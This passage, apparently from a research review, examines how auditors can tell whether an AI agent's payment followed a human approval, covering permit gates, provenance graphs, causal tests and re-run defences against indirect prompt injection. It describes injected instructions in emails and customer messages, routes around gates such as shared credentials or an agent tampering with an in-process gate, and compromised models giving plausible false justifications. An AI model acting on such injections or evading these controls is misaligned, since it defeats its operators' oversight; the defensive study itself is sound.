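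The remaining experiments tested what an auditor can still learn when the logs are gone. They use a method from *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), which gives each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds the keys can estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, its score for identifying agents fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. The method works by making the agents' outputs differ, as records must under Wang's criterion. But it identifies an author, and Nian and colleagues accept that it cannot check whether an action complied with a policy.

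The researchers acknowledge that none of these experiments completed an audit of a deployed system. The experiments therefore provide no estimate of how often an auditor would be unable to reach a verdict from real logs.

### False records, ordinary proof and the choice of histories

A record can have every required field and still be false. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, tested a format for recording decisions by introducing 164 single defects into three invented records. The format's built-in check rejected every record from which a required field had been deleted and accepted all the others, including one in which the claim, the rule and the limits of the decision were empty. Brandes defines further mechanical checks, but a false record passes all of them, so an auditor needs evidence from outside the record to establish its truth. Janssen acknowledges the same limit, saying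 that the criterion provides "legibility, not truthfulness".

Wang's criterion accounts for lies only if *H* includes histories in which somebody lied. Suppose *H* includes a history in which an employee typed all four lines of the Hald log although no approval or payment had taken place. The log is then not enough to establish even whether a policy check took place. Zhao, who proves a closely related lemma, therefore begins by stating who could omit or forge an entry.

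The criterion also requires an answer that is right in every possible history, whereas courts and auditors accept less. A civil court may ask only which account is more likely, and financial auditors seek reasonable assurance. Suppose 10,000 payments leave logs like Hald's and 9,990 of them are in order. An auditor who approves them all is right 99.9% of the time, even though the logs don't distinguish good payments from bad ones. That accuracy may be enough for estimating the company's total losses, but it is much less useful in a dispute over one payment, because people dispute payments when they already have reason to think something went wrong. A fraudster would also choose a method that leaves the usual four log lines.

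The result of the test then depends on which histories count as possible, and the criterion leaves that choice to whoever applies it. Wang ties the test to a deployment's threat model and operating assumptions, which are the company's view of what could go wrong. A weak log passes if the list of possible histories is too short, and no log passes if the list includes every conceivable forgery and malfunction. The company can also legitimately shorten the list by changing the system. If the payment agent has no access to the mailbox or to any other source that could prompt a payment, the forged reminder cannot have triggered the transfer, and the auditor can rule out that history without adding a field to the log.

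## The view that proof comes from a gate every action must pass

Some engineers want to rule out every unauthorised history by changing the system instead of the log. They place a gate between the agent and the bank, and the gate lets a payment through only with a valid permit. If money then arrives in Hald's account, a permit must have existed. On this view, the transfer itself is the evidence of the permit, and the log only documents what the design guarantees.

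Computer-security researchers call such a gate a reference monitor. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that a reference monitor must check every relevant access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to analyse. The first requirement, called complete mediation, means that no action can take effect without passing the check.

### The inference and its premises

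For the Hald payment, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Complete mediation.** Every payment from the company's account passes through the gate, which demands a valid permit.
2. **Correct checker.** The gate issues a permit only for a payment that the rules and the recorded approval allow, and accepts the permit only for that payment.
3. **Protected keys.** Nobody outside the gate can create a permit or use the company's bank credentials.
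4. **Observed effect.** The bank transferred 4,800 euros to Hald's account ending in 17.

It follows that a valid permit for this transfer existed and that the checker had found the transfer allowable. The fourth premise needs evidence from outside the gate, such as a bank statement. However, a permit doesn't show that a payment took place, because the dispatcher may have crashed before sending the request.

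Suppose complete mediation fails because a finance employee can also pay bills on the bank's website. The 4,800 euros may then have left by that route without a permit. If the checker is faulty and compares only the payee's name, it may issue a permit for a payment to account 52. The gate's log then looks orderly, although nobody approved that payment. An intruder who copies the signing key can make a permit that passes inspection even though the checker never received the request.

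Wu and colleagues prove a formal version of this view. Let *x* be an action with every parameter fixed, and let id(*x*) be its digest. If *x* takes effect through the gate, then there was a decision to allow *x*, a record from which that decision follows, and a permit for id(*x*) that changed from "issued" to "consumed". The proof is short because the gate has only one rule for letting an action through, and that rule lists these conditions. The proof also assumes that the component executing the action carries out exactly what the permit covers. Otherwise the gate could approve a payment to account 17 and the component could pay account 52. The researchers restrict the result to actions that go through the gate's own interface, so it can't be used to show that no other route exists.

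### An evidence chain for each change

*OpenKedge* applies the idea mainly to cloud systems, where an agent might delete a server that other services still need. The agent cannot run the cloud provider's commands directly. A change goes through six steps.

1. The agent submits an intent proposal, a structured statement of the outcome it wants, such as shutting down one server.
2. The system collects context, including which services depend on the server and how much traffic it handles.
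3. A policy engine approves the proposal, rejects it or passes it to a person. One sample rule forbids an agent to change an item that a human changed within the past hour, if the agent's trust score is below 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. The system turns an approved proposal into an execution contract, written *C* = (*a*, *R*, *T*) for the action, the resources and the time limit.
5. The change runs under temporary credentials limited to that contract.
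6. It records every stage in an "Intent-to-Execution Evidence Chain", in which digests link the proposal, context, decision, contract and outcome.

The chain rejects any outcome that does not correspond to a contract. This strongly protects data that the system keeps itself, because the system computes its current state from the chain, and a rejected change never enters that state. But a bank does not compute its balances from a customer's log. If a payment bypasses the gate, the money still moves and the chain has no entry for it.

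The paper also claims a theorem of "end-to-end mutation correctness", under which the system's state contains only valid changes that do not conflict. The theorem combines three properties that the design requires, including that every recorded event belongs to a contract. It therefore describes a system that works as specified, so an auditor would still have to confirm that a particular installation does.

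The designers tested a reference implementation in simulations. It rejected proposals to delete a server with active dependants and to reduce capacity during peak traffic, but the paper gives no number of trials or success rate for these tests. When the designers repeatedly submitted the same 10,000 concurrent proposals, they got identical contracts, logs and final states. Policy evaluation took 11 milliseconds on average, and the system handled up to 3,200 changes per second. These results show that the gate is fast and consistent, but it would be just as consistent if one of its rules were wrong.

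### Authority derived from a recorded proof

If one policy engine both approves a request and issues the credentials, a single fault in it can authorise a harmful action. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) adds a layer to the pair's earlier *OpenKedge* design to deal with this. Under their approach, which they call proof-derived authorization, the power to act comes from an approved record of one decision, not from the agent's identity.

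That record is called a justification proof, although it is not a mathematical proof. It has five parts: the proposed change, the context at the time, the policies applied, the assessed risk, and the maximum authority the system may grant. Several evaluators receive the same record, and each signs a verdict to approve, reject or abstain. The prototype has seven evaluators, which check policies, dependencies, risks and simulated effects or refer the case to a person. A high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three kinds of evaluator, and some evaluators can veto changes to protected resources. If the vote succeeds, a broker issues a temporary credential that is no broader than the maximum authority in the record. The median credential for destructive actions lasted five minutes.

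The evidence chain then stores the proposal, the context, the votes, including dissenting ones, the credential, the attempted change and the observed outcome. It also stores refused requests. An auditor could see, for example, that the dependency evaluator voted against a deletion but the others outvoted it.

He and Yu state four assumptions behind their guarantee. The platform must enforce the credential's limits, nobody may secretly alter or delete the evidence, the voting rule must work as configured, and the stored proof must match the attempted change. The first assumption matters most because if the bank or cloud service accepts requests that exceed the credential's limits, even a perfect record of the vote won't prevent them.

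The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud services and sent 10,000 synthetic requests through a simulated environment. Of these, 2,400 were unsafe, for example because they relied on outdated information or targeted protected resources. The prototype blocked or escalated all of the unsafe requests. A comparison system checked the policy first but then let the agent act with its standing credentials, and it allowed 336 of them.

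The first result is less informative than it looks, because a gate that refused every request would also block all 2,400 unsafe ones. The paper does not report how many of the 7,600 admissible requests the prototype wrongly held up. The comparison figures are also hard to reconcile. The researchers attribute all 336 of the comparison system's failures to outdated or missing information. But in 300 of those failures, the agent tried to change the action, the resource or the time after approval, which leaves only 36 for outdated or missing information.

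Removing parts of the prototype produced more useful evidence. Without the temporary credentials, the system still recorded decisions, but all 300 altered requests could run. Without the evidence chain, the gate still worked, but auditors could reconstruct only 52.1% of the authorisations, compared with 99.9% for the full system. In this simulation, the gate kept unsafe changes out, but auditors also needed the log to work out why it had let the others through.

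### A log of decisions only

*Faramesh* distinguishes the gate from its log most clearly. The gate first converts each request into a standard form, so that requests with the same meaning get the same digest. It then evaluates the action against the policy and the current state of the system, and returns "permit", "defer" or "deny". A human approval only changes the recorded state, and the gate must then evaluate the action again. If the result is "permit", the gate signs a permit for that digest, and the executing component checks the permit.

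Each decision produces a record with seven fields: a sequence number, the digest of the action, the policy version, the digest of the state, the decision, the time, and the digest of the previous record. By design, the log excludes tool calls and their effects. For the Hald payment, it would contain a "permit" entry but nothing about whether the dispatcher sent the request or the bank replied. The paper acknowledges that such a log cannot prove that the systems behind the gate complied.

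An auditor needs the original action, policy and state to repeat a decision, because the record holds only two digests and a version number. The paper's claim that replay needs no data beyond the record is therefore too strong. The manager's approval is part of the state, so if the company loses its copy of the state, the auditor can't read the approval from the log.

The system also has a "shadow mode", which companies might use to try out a policy. In this mode, the gate evaluates and records requests without enforcing its decisions. None of the seven fields records the mode, so a "permit" entry looks the same whether or not the gate could have stopped the payment. An auditor would need separate evidence that enforcement was on at the time.

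The developers tested the gate on a single workstation. They made 10,000 attempts at each of three bypasses: calling a tool directly, reaching it through a different software library, and reusing an old permit for a new request. They made another 50,000 attempts under an outdated policy. None succeeded. The tools in this test refused any request without a matching permit, so the test measured whether that refusal worked. One passage in the paper requires real tools to check for a permit, but another treats the check as an optional extra defence.

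The paper also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which seems to contradict the perfect score. It defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts that resulted in an execution without a valid permit, so 0.9993 would mean about seven unpermitted executions in every 10,000 attempts. The paper attributes the gap to deliberately malformed requests and injected faults. Perhaps the developers counted attempts that the tools rejected, in which case the figure does not measure coverage as defined.

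### A release contract and a grant

Wu and colleagues offer EBL-Core, a conformance profile (a list of requirements that different products could meet) for the last point at which a system can still stop an action. EBL-Core separates the decision to allow an action from the permit to carry it out.

In their example, a treasury department may transfer up to 10,000 units of the digital currency USDC to one named recipient. The agent proposes a transfer of 7,500. The gate checks it against a root policy with a limit of 10,000 and an operational policy with a limit of 9,000. The operational policy can tighten the root policy but not weaken it. The gate also requires evidence that the recipient is on an approved list, that the balance is sufficient and that enough people have approved the transfer. Missing, expired, unknown or contradictory evidence counts as a failure.

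If everything passes, the gate creates a release contract, which records the decision and the conditions for acting on it. The contract does not authorize the transfer. A separate step issues a grant, which permits this one transfer. When someone tries to use the grant, a step called redemption, the gate checks the action, policies, evidence and time again. In the Hald case, a manager who withdrew the approval at 14:05:13 could still stop the payment if the withdrawal reached the gate before redemption.

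With each decision, the gate also produces a decision derivation. This concerns the gate's verdict and not the agent's reasons. It is a structured record showing that the decision follows from the recorded policies and inputs:

Γ(*K*, *P*, *I*, *x*, *E*, *C*, *t*) = (*d*, *r*, *π*)

Here Γ is the decision procedure, *K* the root policy, *P* the operational policy, *I* the stated intent, *x* the proposed action, *E* the evidence, *C* the context and *t* the time. The outputs are the decision *d*, the reason *r* and the derivation *π*.

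For the Hald payment, the inputs might include the manager's approval of 4,800 euros, a supplier file with the account ending in 17, and a rule that payments must match both. The derivation would list three steps: the amount matches, the account matches and the approval is current. The decision would therefore be "allow", and an auditor who repeats the steps with the same inputs must get the same answer. This works only if the gate uses no undeclared source, such as a hidden clock or a language model's judgement. If a model assesses whether an invoice looks genuine, its answer has to be in the record as evidence before the gate uses it.

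The auditor has then confirmed the reasoning but not the evidence it started from. If a thief had changed the supplier file to account 52 and the agent proposed a payment to that account, the derivation would still be valid. It would also remain valid if the bank later rejected the transfer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a verified derivation shows neither that the evidence is accurate nor that the authorised effect occurred.

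Their reference implementation is a small Python program that handles one kind of transfer and holds permits in memory. All 34 decision tests and 15 tests of contracts and grants gave the expected results. A separate verifier recomputed the decisions, but it used the same code for standard forms and digests, so a fault in that code could cause errors in both programs. During development, the two programs differed on whether an empty recipient field made a request malformed or put it outside the stated intent. The researchers then changed both to match the written specification. This is modest evidence that recomputing decisions exposes ambiguous rules. The researchers do not claim that the program is ready for real payments or provides complete mediation.

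### Which links the gates close

A policy in any of the four designs can require a matching approval. If the gate works, the Hald payment could not have gone out without one. This establishes more than the four-line log does, but it does not prove that the payment followed from the approval. The forged reminder could still have prompted the agent to propose the payment, and the gate would have let it through because the manager had approved the same payment.

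The designs differ more on the other three links.

| Design | Parameter integrity | Use of the permit before the effect | Commit by the external system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenKedge* | Limits the action and resource; covers the amount only if the contract's action includes it | Sets a time limit but describes no step that marks the contract as used | Records the outcome it observes |
| He and Yu | Checks the action, resource, time and any added conditions | Sets a time limit but describes no step that marks the credential as used | Records the outcome it observes |
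| *Faramesh* | Ties the permit to a digest of the whole action | Marks single-use actions as consumed | Leaves effects out of the log |
| Wu and colleagues | Tie the grant to a digest of the complete action | Require use of the grant and the effect to form one indivisible step | Leave the outcome outside the profile |

The entries describe what each design specifies, and an installation may do less. The gap in the first two rows matters for payments because a credential meant to allow one transfer of 4,800 euros within five minutes might allow the same transfer twice. He and Yu tested whether an agent could reuse a credential for a different action or resource, or after it had expired, but did not report a test that repeated the approved action before the credential expired.

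### Objections and the designers' replies

One objection is that a gate provides no evidence about actions that bypass it. *Faramesh* addresses this by defining any system with a route around the gate as non-conforming, but an auditor still has to find out whether a particular company's system conforms. Wu and colleagues leave the question of other routes to whoever installs the system, and even their highest level of conformance doesn't establish that there are none.

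An auditor can partly test the premise by comparing the gate's permits with the bank's complete list of transfers. A transfer without a permit proves that something bypassed the gate. If every transfer has a permit, the auditor has good evidence that nobody used another route during that period, even if one existed. This assumes that nobody could have created missing permits afterwards.

The protection a gate gives also depends on where it runs. In the simplest arrangement of *Faramesh*, the gate and the agent typically share a process or a computer. The paper holds that the guarantees stay the same, but it also says that embedding the gate in the agent's software assumes the host has not been compromised. An agent that can run its own code on that host might tamper with the gate or read its keys, so a separate machine would give better protection.

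Shared credentials create another way around the gate. In the simulation by He and Yu, an agent with a standing account could change 450 resources on average, compared with exactly one under a temporary credential. Temporary credentials help only if the old ones are removed. If the agent, an administrator or another program keeps a standing password for the same bank account, whoever holds it can bypass the gate. Some services offer only broad permissions. The researchers say the broker should then enforce the narrower limit itself or refuse to issue a credential. If a bank offers only a general right to make payments, the broker would have to keep that right to itself, and the auditor would have to trust the broker.

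The delay is small for consequential actions. Decisions in He and Yu's prototype averaged 58.3 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than about 171 milliseconds. The median in the workstation test of *Faramesh* was 2.24 milliseconds, though the two systems did different work on different hardware. He and Yu accept that the extra storage and complexity are not worth it for routine reads and other low-risk operations. Refusals could be a bigger problem than delay. These gates are meant to block or hold an action when they cannot reach a decision, so an outage could stop every supplier payment. The designers present this as a safety feature, and they did not measure how much it would cost a business.

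Faults in the gate are the hardest problem to answer, because the gate usually also writes the log. If it accepts a wrong account, it records an ordinary permit. He and Yu respond by using several independent evaluators. In one test of 200 cases with malformed output, the group stopped 61 that a single evaluator would have let through. But the evaluators all read the same justification proof. He and Yu acknowledge that a proof built on outdated information may lead to the wrong decision, and that evaluators with the same data source or blind spot offer less protection than their number suggests.

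Replaying the decision with separately written software could catch a programming error if the stored inputs are correct. It would not reveal a bad policy, because the same policy would give the same answer again. None of the designs is claimed to withstand a takeover of the whole gate. *OpenKedge* excludes tampering by administrators, and He and Yu exclude an attacker who controls the evaluators, the broker and the evidence store together. Against such an attacker, a permit in the log would be no better evidence than the four lines about Hald.

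## Whether the approval caused the action

A gate can ensure that the Hald payment had a valid permit, but a forged reminder could still have prompted the agent to propose it. Someone who says the payment derived from the approval may therefore also be claiming that the payee, amount and account number came from sources the company had approved, or that the agent proposed the payment because the manager had approved it.

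Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose the company receives an email, apparently from Hald, requesting payment of the March bill. An agent that pays because of the approval may still copy the account number from the email, and the money may go to a thief. Another agent may pay because of the email but take every value from the company's supplier file, so that the money reaches Hald.

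### Tracing where the data came from

A provenance graph records which items went into making which others. Many such graphs build on PROV-DM, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. It distinguishes entities (such as files and messages), activities, and the people or programs involved, and links them by relations such as "used" and "generated". A graph of the Hald payment might contain these links:

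```
agent's last step   generated   payment request
agent's last step   used        manager's approval
agent's last step   used        supplier file
agent's last step   used        email about the March bill
```

An auditor can follow the links back from the payment request to everything the agent received as input. But a language model receives that input as one long text, so the graph has the same "used" link to the approval as to the email.

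*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on the provenance of agents' actions and sorts the possible links into nine relations, grouped by the kind of evidence that establishes them.

| Family | Relations | How to establish them |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support, contradict, invalidate | Compare the contents of the two items |
| Content derivation | Derive | Check whether one content is a transformation of the other |
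| Causal dependence | Trigger, depend on | Remove or change the earlier item and run the agent again, unless the surrounding software started the step in response to an event |
| Procedural dependence | Use, generate, update | Usually, read what the surrounding software recorded |

This scheme does not treat order in time as a relation, so an approval is not linked to a payment just because it came four seconds earlier. The log can establish that the agent's last step used the approval, but a "depend on" relation always has to be inferred, for example by running the agent again. The survey also distinguishes influence from justification. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. In the Hald case the reverse may be true, because the manager's approval supports the payment even if it did not influence the agent.

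The survey found that none of the 25 benchmark entries in its catalogue tests a complete provenance chain. This finding applies only to the works in the survey, which the researchers found by following citations from 15 starting papers and classified without an independent second coder.

A provenance graph can also be incomplete because somebody left part of it out. *VCAUSE* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for companies that store their computers' event logs with a cloud provider. An investigator picks one version of a file or program, and the provider returns everything connected to it by a path through the graph. Each node has two digests, one covering the paths that lead to it and one covering the paths that lead away. The investigator uses these to check that the provider neither altered nor omitted anything. The prototype processed 25 million log entries in two minutes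 and produced a proof for an analysis of 100,000 nodes in 49 milliseconds. It added less than 1% to the computing load on the company's machines and 3.36% to the load in the cloud.

For the Hald payment, such a proof would stop a provider from secretly omitting the email from the agent's sources. But the paper calls two items causally related whenever a path joins them, and a path, like Lamport's "happened before" relation, shows only that one item could have influenced the other.

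### Whose authority a value carries

A value copied from an approved source can still reflect somebody else's decision. Suppose the supplier file lists two accounts for Hald, and the email asks the agent to use the older one. The account number then comes from the company's own file, but the email determined which number the agent copied. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, therefore tracks what influenced each value as well as where its characters came from.

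The system labels every source as trusted or as writable by outsiders. A field that selects or controls an action, such as the recipient, may depend only on trusted sources or on a value that trusted code has checked and released for that one field. For example, a file path from an error log may fill a request's path field after this check, but text from the same log can't fill the approval field. A separate check covers whether the agent should make the call at all and whether it may repeat it. If an outsider's email influenced the decision to pay, the system should refuse the payment even when every field is correct.

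Because that influence is hard to detect afterwards, the system is meant to prevent it. When a company runs the model itself, the software can generate each protected field from a reduced prompt that leaves out the untrusted text, so the email cannot directly influence the account number. When another company hosts the model, the system can record only which inputs it supplied for each field and has no evidence of how the provider processed them.

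In a comparison of 192 cases, checking only the request's format let an unauthorised action through every time. The full system let none through and allowed all the harmless actions. In 400 episodes with coding agents, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call reaching execution, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. Of the other 169 episodes, the software could not parse the model's output in 73, the action received no authorisation in 61, and an authorised action failed to complete the task in 35.

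Santos-Grueiro also ran 720 episodes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in what they read. Agents safely completed 199 of the episodes across six test conditions. The gate admitted 204 calls without an observed breach, which is fewer chances for a breach than one would expect from 720 episodes. In a test of 240 freely written requests, the models proposed 45 unauthorised fields and 16 unauthorised calls, and the gate stopped all of them.

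These results support the use of authority labels, provided that people assign them correctly and no action bypasses the gate. They don't establish the agent's reason for paying. The Hald payment depends on the supplier file for its account number, but that doesn't make the file the agent's reason for paying.

### When the approval and the email would each have sufficed

The usual test of whether one event caused another is whether the second would have happened without the first. Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015) trace this but-for test to the philosopher David Hume in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*. Their paper concerns actual causes, meaning what brought about one particular event. "John's smoking caused John's cancer" is a claim about an actual cause, whereas "smoking causes cancer" is a general claim.

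The test fails when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose the agent pays Hald's bill if the manager has approved it or if an email asks for it, and this time both have happened.

| Approval | Email | Does the agent propose the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No |

The agent would have proposed the payment if only the approval or only the email had been present. Neither therefore counts as a cause under the but-for test, although the agent would not have proposed the payment without at least one of them.

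Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual cause that handles such cases. It describes a situation with equations. For Hald, the equation would be *P* = *A* or *E*, where *P* is the proposal, *A* the approval and *E* the email. Their original definition lets the investigator change other circumstances before applying the test. If the email is removed, the proposal depends on the approval, so the approval counts as a cause. The email counts as a cause by the same reasoning. Halpern later revised the definition so that the investigator may hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. Under the revision, the approval and the email are each part of a single cause.

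Neither version would let an auditor conclude that the agent acted on the approval and not the email. Both also need the equation for what the agent would have done in all four rows of the table, but the log covers only the row that occurred.

If a gate refuses any payment without an approval, the Hald payment could not have gone out without one. Under the but-for test, the approval is therefore a cause of the payment, even if the agent reacted only to the email. To learn about the agent's choice, an auditor has to apply the test to the proposal the agent sent to the gate rather than to the payment itself.

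### Finding causes from program logs

Datta and colleagues developed a method for identifying the actions that caused a security violation. In their main example, a user wants to log in to a server and checks the server's key with three notaries, services that vouch for encryption keys. The user accepts the key if at least two notaries vouch for it. All three falsely vouch for an attacker's key, so the user sends the attacker the password, and the attacker gets into the account.

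The method first finds the smallest initial part of the log that is enough to reproduce the violation. The investigator tests this by considering the runs in which the programs interact as recorded and all other actions are absent. The investigator then removes actions called progress enablers, which a program had to wait for but whose content made no difference. The user had to hear from all three notaries, but two false answers were enough to produce the violation. The method therefore finds three independent causes, each of which leaves out a different notary's answer as a progress enabler.

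The user followed every rule but is still part of each cause, because the attack needed the password. A person can therefore cause a violation without deserving blame for it. The researchers use the film *Flight* to illustrate the opposite case, in which someone breaks a rule without causing the harm. A pilot takes drugs before a flight, but the plane goes into a dive because the maintenance staff failed to replace a part.

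Similar reasoning would presumably list the approval and the email as independent causes in the Hald case. But besides a log, the investigator needs the programs that the parties ran and a precise statement of the property that the run violated. A payment of the right amount to the right account may violate no property, in which case the method can't be applied. The paper's formal model also covers only simple programs without branches or loops. The researchers expect the definition to extend to other systems, but language models are particularly difficult because the same input can lead to different actions.

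### Inferring a purpose from behaviour

An auditor who does not have the agent's program might compare its behaviour with what the approved purpose required. Privacy researchers have studied this problem because many rules allow staff to use personal data only for a stated purpose. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) treats an action as being for a purpose if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose. It models planning as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the available actions, the probability of each result and a score for how well each result serves the purpose. The auditor calculates which behaviour would best serve the purpose and compares it with the log.

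The comparison counts against the claimed purpose if no best plan for that purpose contains the logged behaviour. A second transfer of 4,800 euros, for example, does not help settle a bill the company has already paid. A match does not confirm the purpose, because the agent may have had another reason to act. One transfer of the right amount to the right account is the best way to settle the March bill, but the email also asked for it. A mismatch is weaker evidence with a language model than with a careful planner, because the model may have pursued the claimed purpose and chosen a poor step.

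Petković, Prandi and Zannone, in *Purpose Control* (2011), represent a purpose as a business process and replay the audit trail against it. The process for paying Hald might be to register the bill, compare it with the order, obtain an approval and then pay. If the agent paid before anyone compared the bill with the order, the replay would show a deviation. If every step happened in the right order, it would show none, even if the email had prompted the payment.

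*An Audit Logic for Accountability*, a 2005 workshop paper by Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, describes a system in which agents may act without prior permission but must later prove to an authority that a policy allowed what they did. One example policy lets people over 21 have an alcoholic drink if they pay ten dollars. The proof uses a certificate of age and a logged payment, and it would be the same whatever the person's reason for drinking. Like the decision derivation in Wu and colleagues' gate, the proof shows that a justification existed but doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

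### Re-running the agent with something removed

A company can run a language model again on the same input without the approval, to see whether it still takes the action. This is close to making a finance clerk forget an approval and decide again, which an auditor can't do. Security researchers already use such re-runs against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The forged email about Hald's bill would be an attack of this type.

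*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time with the same tool outputs but a neutral task in place of the user's. If the agent makes a similar tool call anyway, the call probably did not depend on the user's task, and the system stops it. In tests of four kinds of attack on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 68.04% of tasks with the defence, compared with 80.41% without it. The defence also roughly doubled the cost of using the model.

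The system raised false alarms on nine of the harmless tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list. The researchers consider these real risks, but the cases also show that an action can follow an outsider's text and still be what the user asked for. The neutral task also tells the model to carry out any instructions it finds, so the re-run may produce a payment that the email alone would not have caused in normal operation.

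He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, do the reverse. They keep the user's task and rewrite the outside material so that it conveys the same facts with less force as an instruction. "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. If the proposed call disappears in the re-run, the system treats it as driven by the outside material. The quantity they want to estimate is the control effect:

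CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability of call *c* with the original material, and *p*₀(*c*) is its probability when the material can inform the agent but not steer it. Commercial models usually don't provide these probabilities, so the system reruns the agent and checks whether it makes an equivalent call again. The system keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed, because the two runs may otherwise differ for unrelated reasons.

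This defence stopped every standard attack in tests with four models, but it reduced performance on harmless tasks by about 3% and about doubled token use. When attackers knew the defence and could adapt to it, 6.6% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for the other defences in that test. The researchers excluded cases in which the user had left the decision entirely to the outside material.

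Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, compare the influence of the user's request with that of each piece of outside material. For an item *X*, they calculate how much the action's log-probability falls when they remove it:

Δ(*X*) = log *P*(action | everything) − log *P*(action | everything except *X*)

The system divides the result by the length of the action's text. By default, it intervenes if any outside item scores higher than the user's request. In a simulated shop where attackers adapted their instructions to the conversation, this cut the success rate of attacks with Gemini 3 Pro from 88.87% to 3.65%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 73.57% to 70.96%. A smaller model usually calculates the scores, so they measure how that model responds to the text and are only indirect evidence of how the agent does.

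The three defences could disagree about the Hald payment if the approval and the email were each enough to cause it. Zhu and colleagues' system would probably flag the payment, because the email leads to it without the approval. He and colleagues' system would probably allow it, because the approval leads to it even when the email no longer influences the agent. Suppose the agent pays with probability 0.96 when it has both texts, 0.94 without the approval and 0.95 without the email. In Kim and colleagues' calculation, the approval then scores about 0.021 and the email about 0.010, before the adjustment for length. Their system would allow the payment based on these scores, but both are near zero because removing either text barely changes the probability of payment, which is the but-for problem again.

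The low attack rates do not show which defence would be right about Hald. AgentDojo combines a user's task with a separate task from an attacker and measures whether the attacker's task succeeds, so it offers little evidence about an email that asks for the same payment a manager has approved.

### What fifty re-runs would show

A single re-run may mislead because the model's output can vary between runs. Suppose an auditor restores the agent's situation just before the Hald payment, then runs the agent 50 times with the approval and 50 times without it, keeping the email in place each time. The agent proposes the payment in 48 of the runs with the approval and in 3 of the runs without it.

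The approval clearly makes the payment more likely. The 95% confidence intervals for the payment rate are about 87% to 99% with the approval and about 2% to 16% without it. But the agent also paid three times without approval, so the approval could have been present but irrelevant to the logged payment. None of the 100 runs was the logged run, so the experiment supports only a general claim about how this agent behaves, like the claim that smoking causes cancer.

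Rerunning the agent with and without the approval can still support an estimate of how likely it is that the logged payment depended on the approval. If the percentages were exact, the agent would pay in 96 of 100 runs with the approval, and at most 6 of those payments would have happened without it. At least 90 of the 96, or about 94%, would therefore have depended on the approval. Using the less favourable ends of the two intervals lowers this minimum to about 81%. Both figures assume that the restored situation matches the original and that there is a definite fact about what would have happened in each run without the approval. Such an estimate might persuade a civil court, but it does not prove that the approval caused the logged payment.

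But if the email were usually enough by itself, the agent might pay in 48 of 50 runs with the approval and 47 of 50 without it, and the approval would seem irrelevant. The auditor would need two more sets of runs, one without the email and one with neither text, to discover that either text was sufficient.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses repeated runs to test each step of an agent's work separately. In the main example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on the refund and then issues it. Blaming the step that issued the refund would miss the earlier decision, so Shah's software goes back to each step, reruns the model from the same situation, and records how often the bad outcome returns.

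Repeating an early step also redoes every random choice after it, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome by a statistically clear amount, after which the agent was effectively committed.

When several steps interact, Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the difference each step makes over all the orders in which the steps could be added. In an artificial test where the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, the method assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third almost nothing. The total was 0.909, close to the correct value of 0.91. The same calculation would give the approval and the email in the Hald table one half each. This avoids the but-for test's conclusion that neither mattered, but it only divides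 credit by a rule and doesn't show which text the agent acted on.

Other methods change a step instead of repeating it. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes techniques that delete, replace or neutralise an event and measure how the result changes. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose small corrections to a step and then re-runs the steps that depend on it. If no software can run the changed steps, it predicts their results, which is weaker evidence than running them.

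All these methods need records that ordinary logs may not hold. Shah's software requires the exact instructions, tool descriptions and message history at the step in question, so digests of them would not be enough. The same model must also still be available. Even then, a hosted model's output can vary at settings meant to remove randomness, so Shah reports how often a replay reproduces the original action rather than assuming it will. The replay must not send real money, so an auditor would need a simulated bank that replies as the real one did. Shah's demonstrations all use simulated tools, and the numerical tests use artificial cases with known causes.

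### The agent's own explanation

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the Hald agent may have written that it was paying because the manager had approved the bill. Wang and colleagues call a link that rests on such a statement "declared", the weakest kind of evidence in their scheme. The statement is the model's output, not an observation of how it arrived at the action. A model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored item it never mentions.

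The risk is greater when there may have been an attack. He and colleagues warn that a compromised model can produce a plausible justification for a harmful action, so they chose not to rely on the agent's account at all. Asking another model to read the transcript doesn't solve the problem either. Shah cites a benchmark of failures in groups of agents, in which the best methods identified the step responsible only about 14% of the time.

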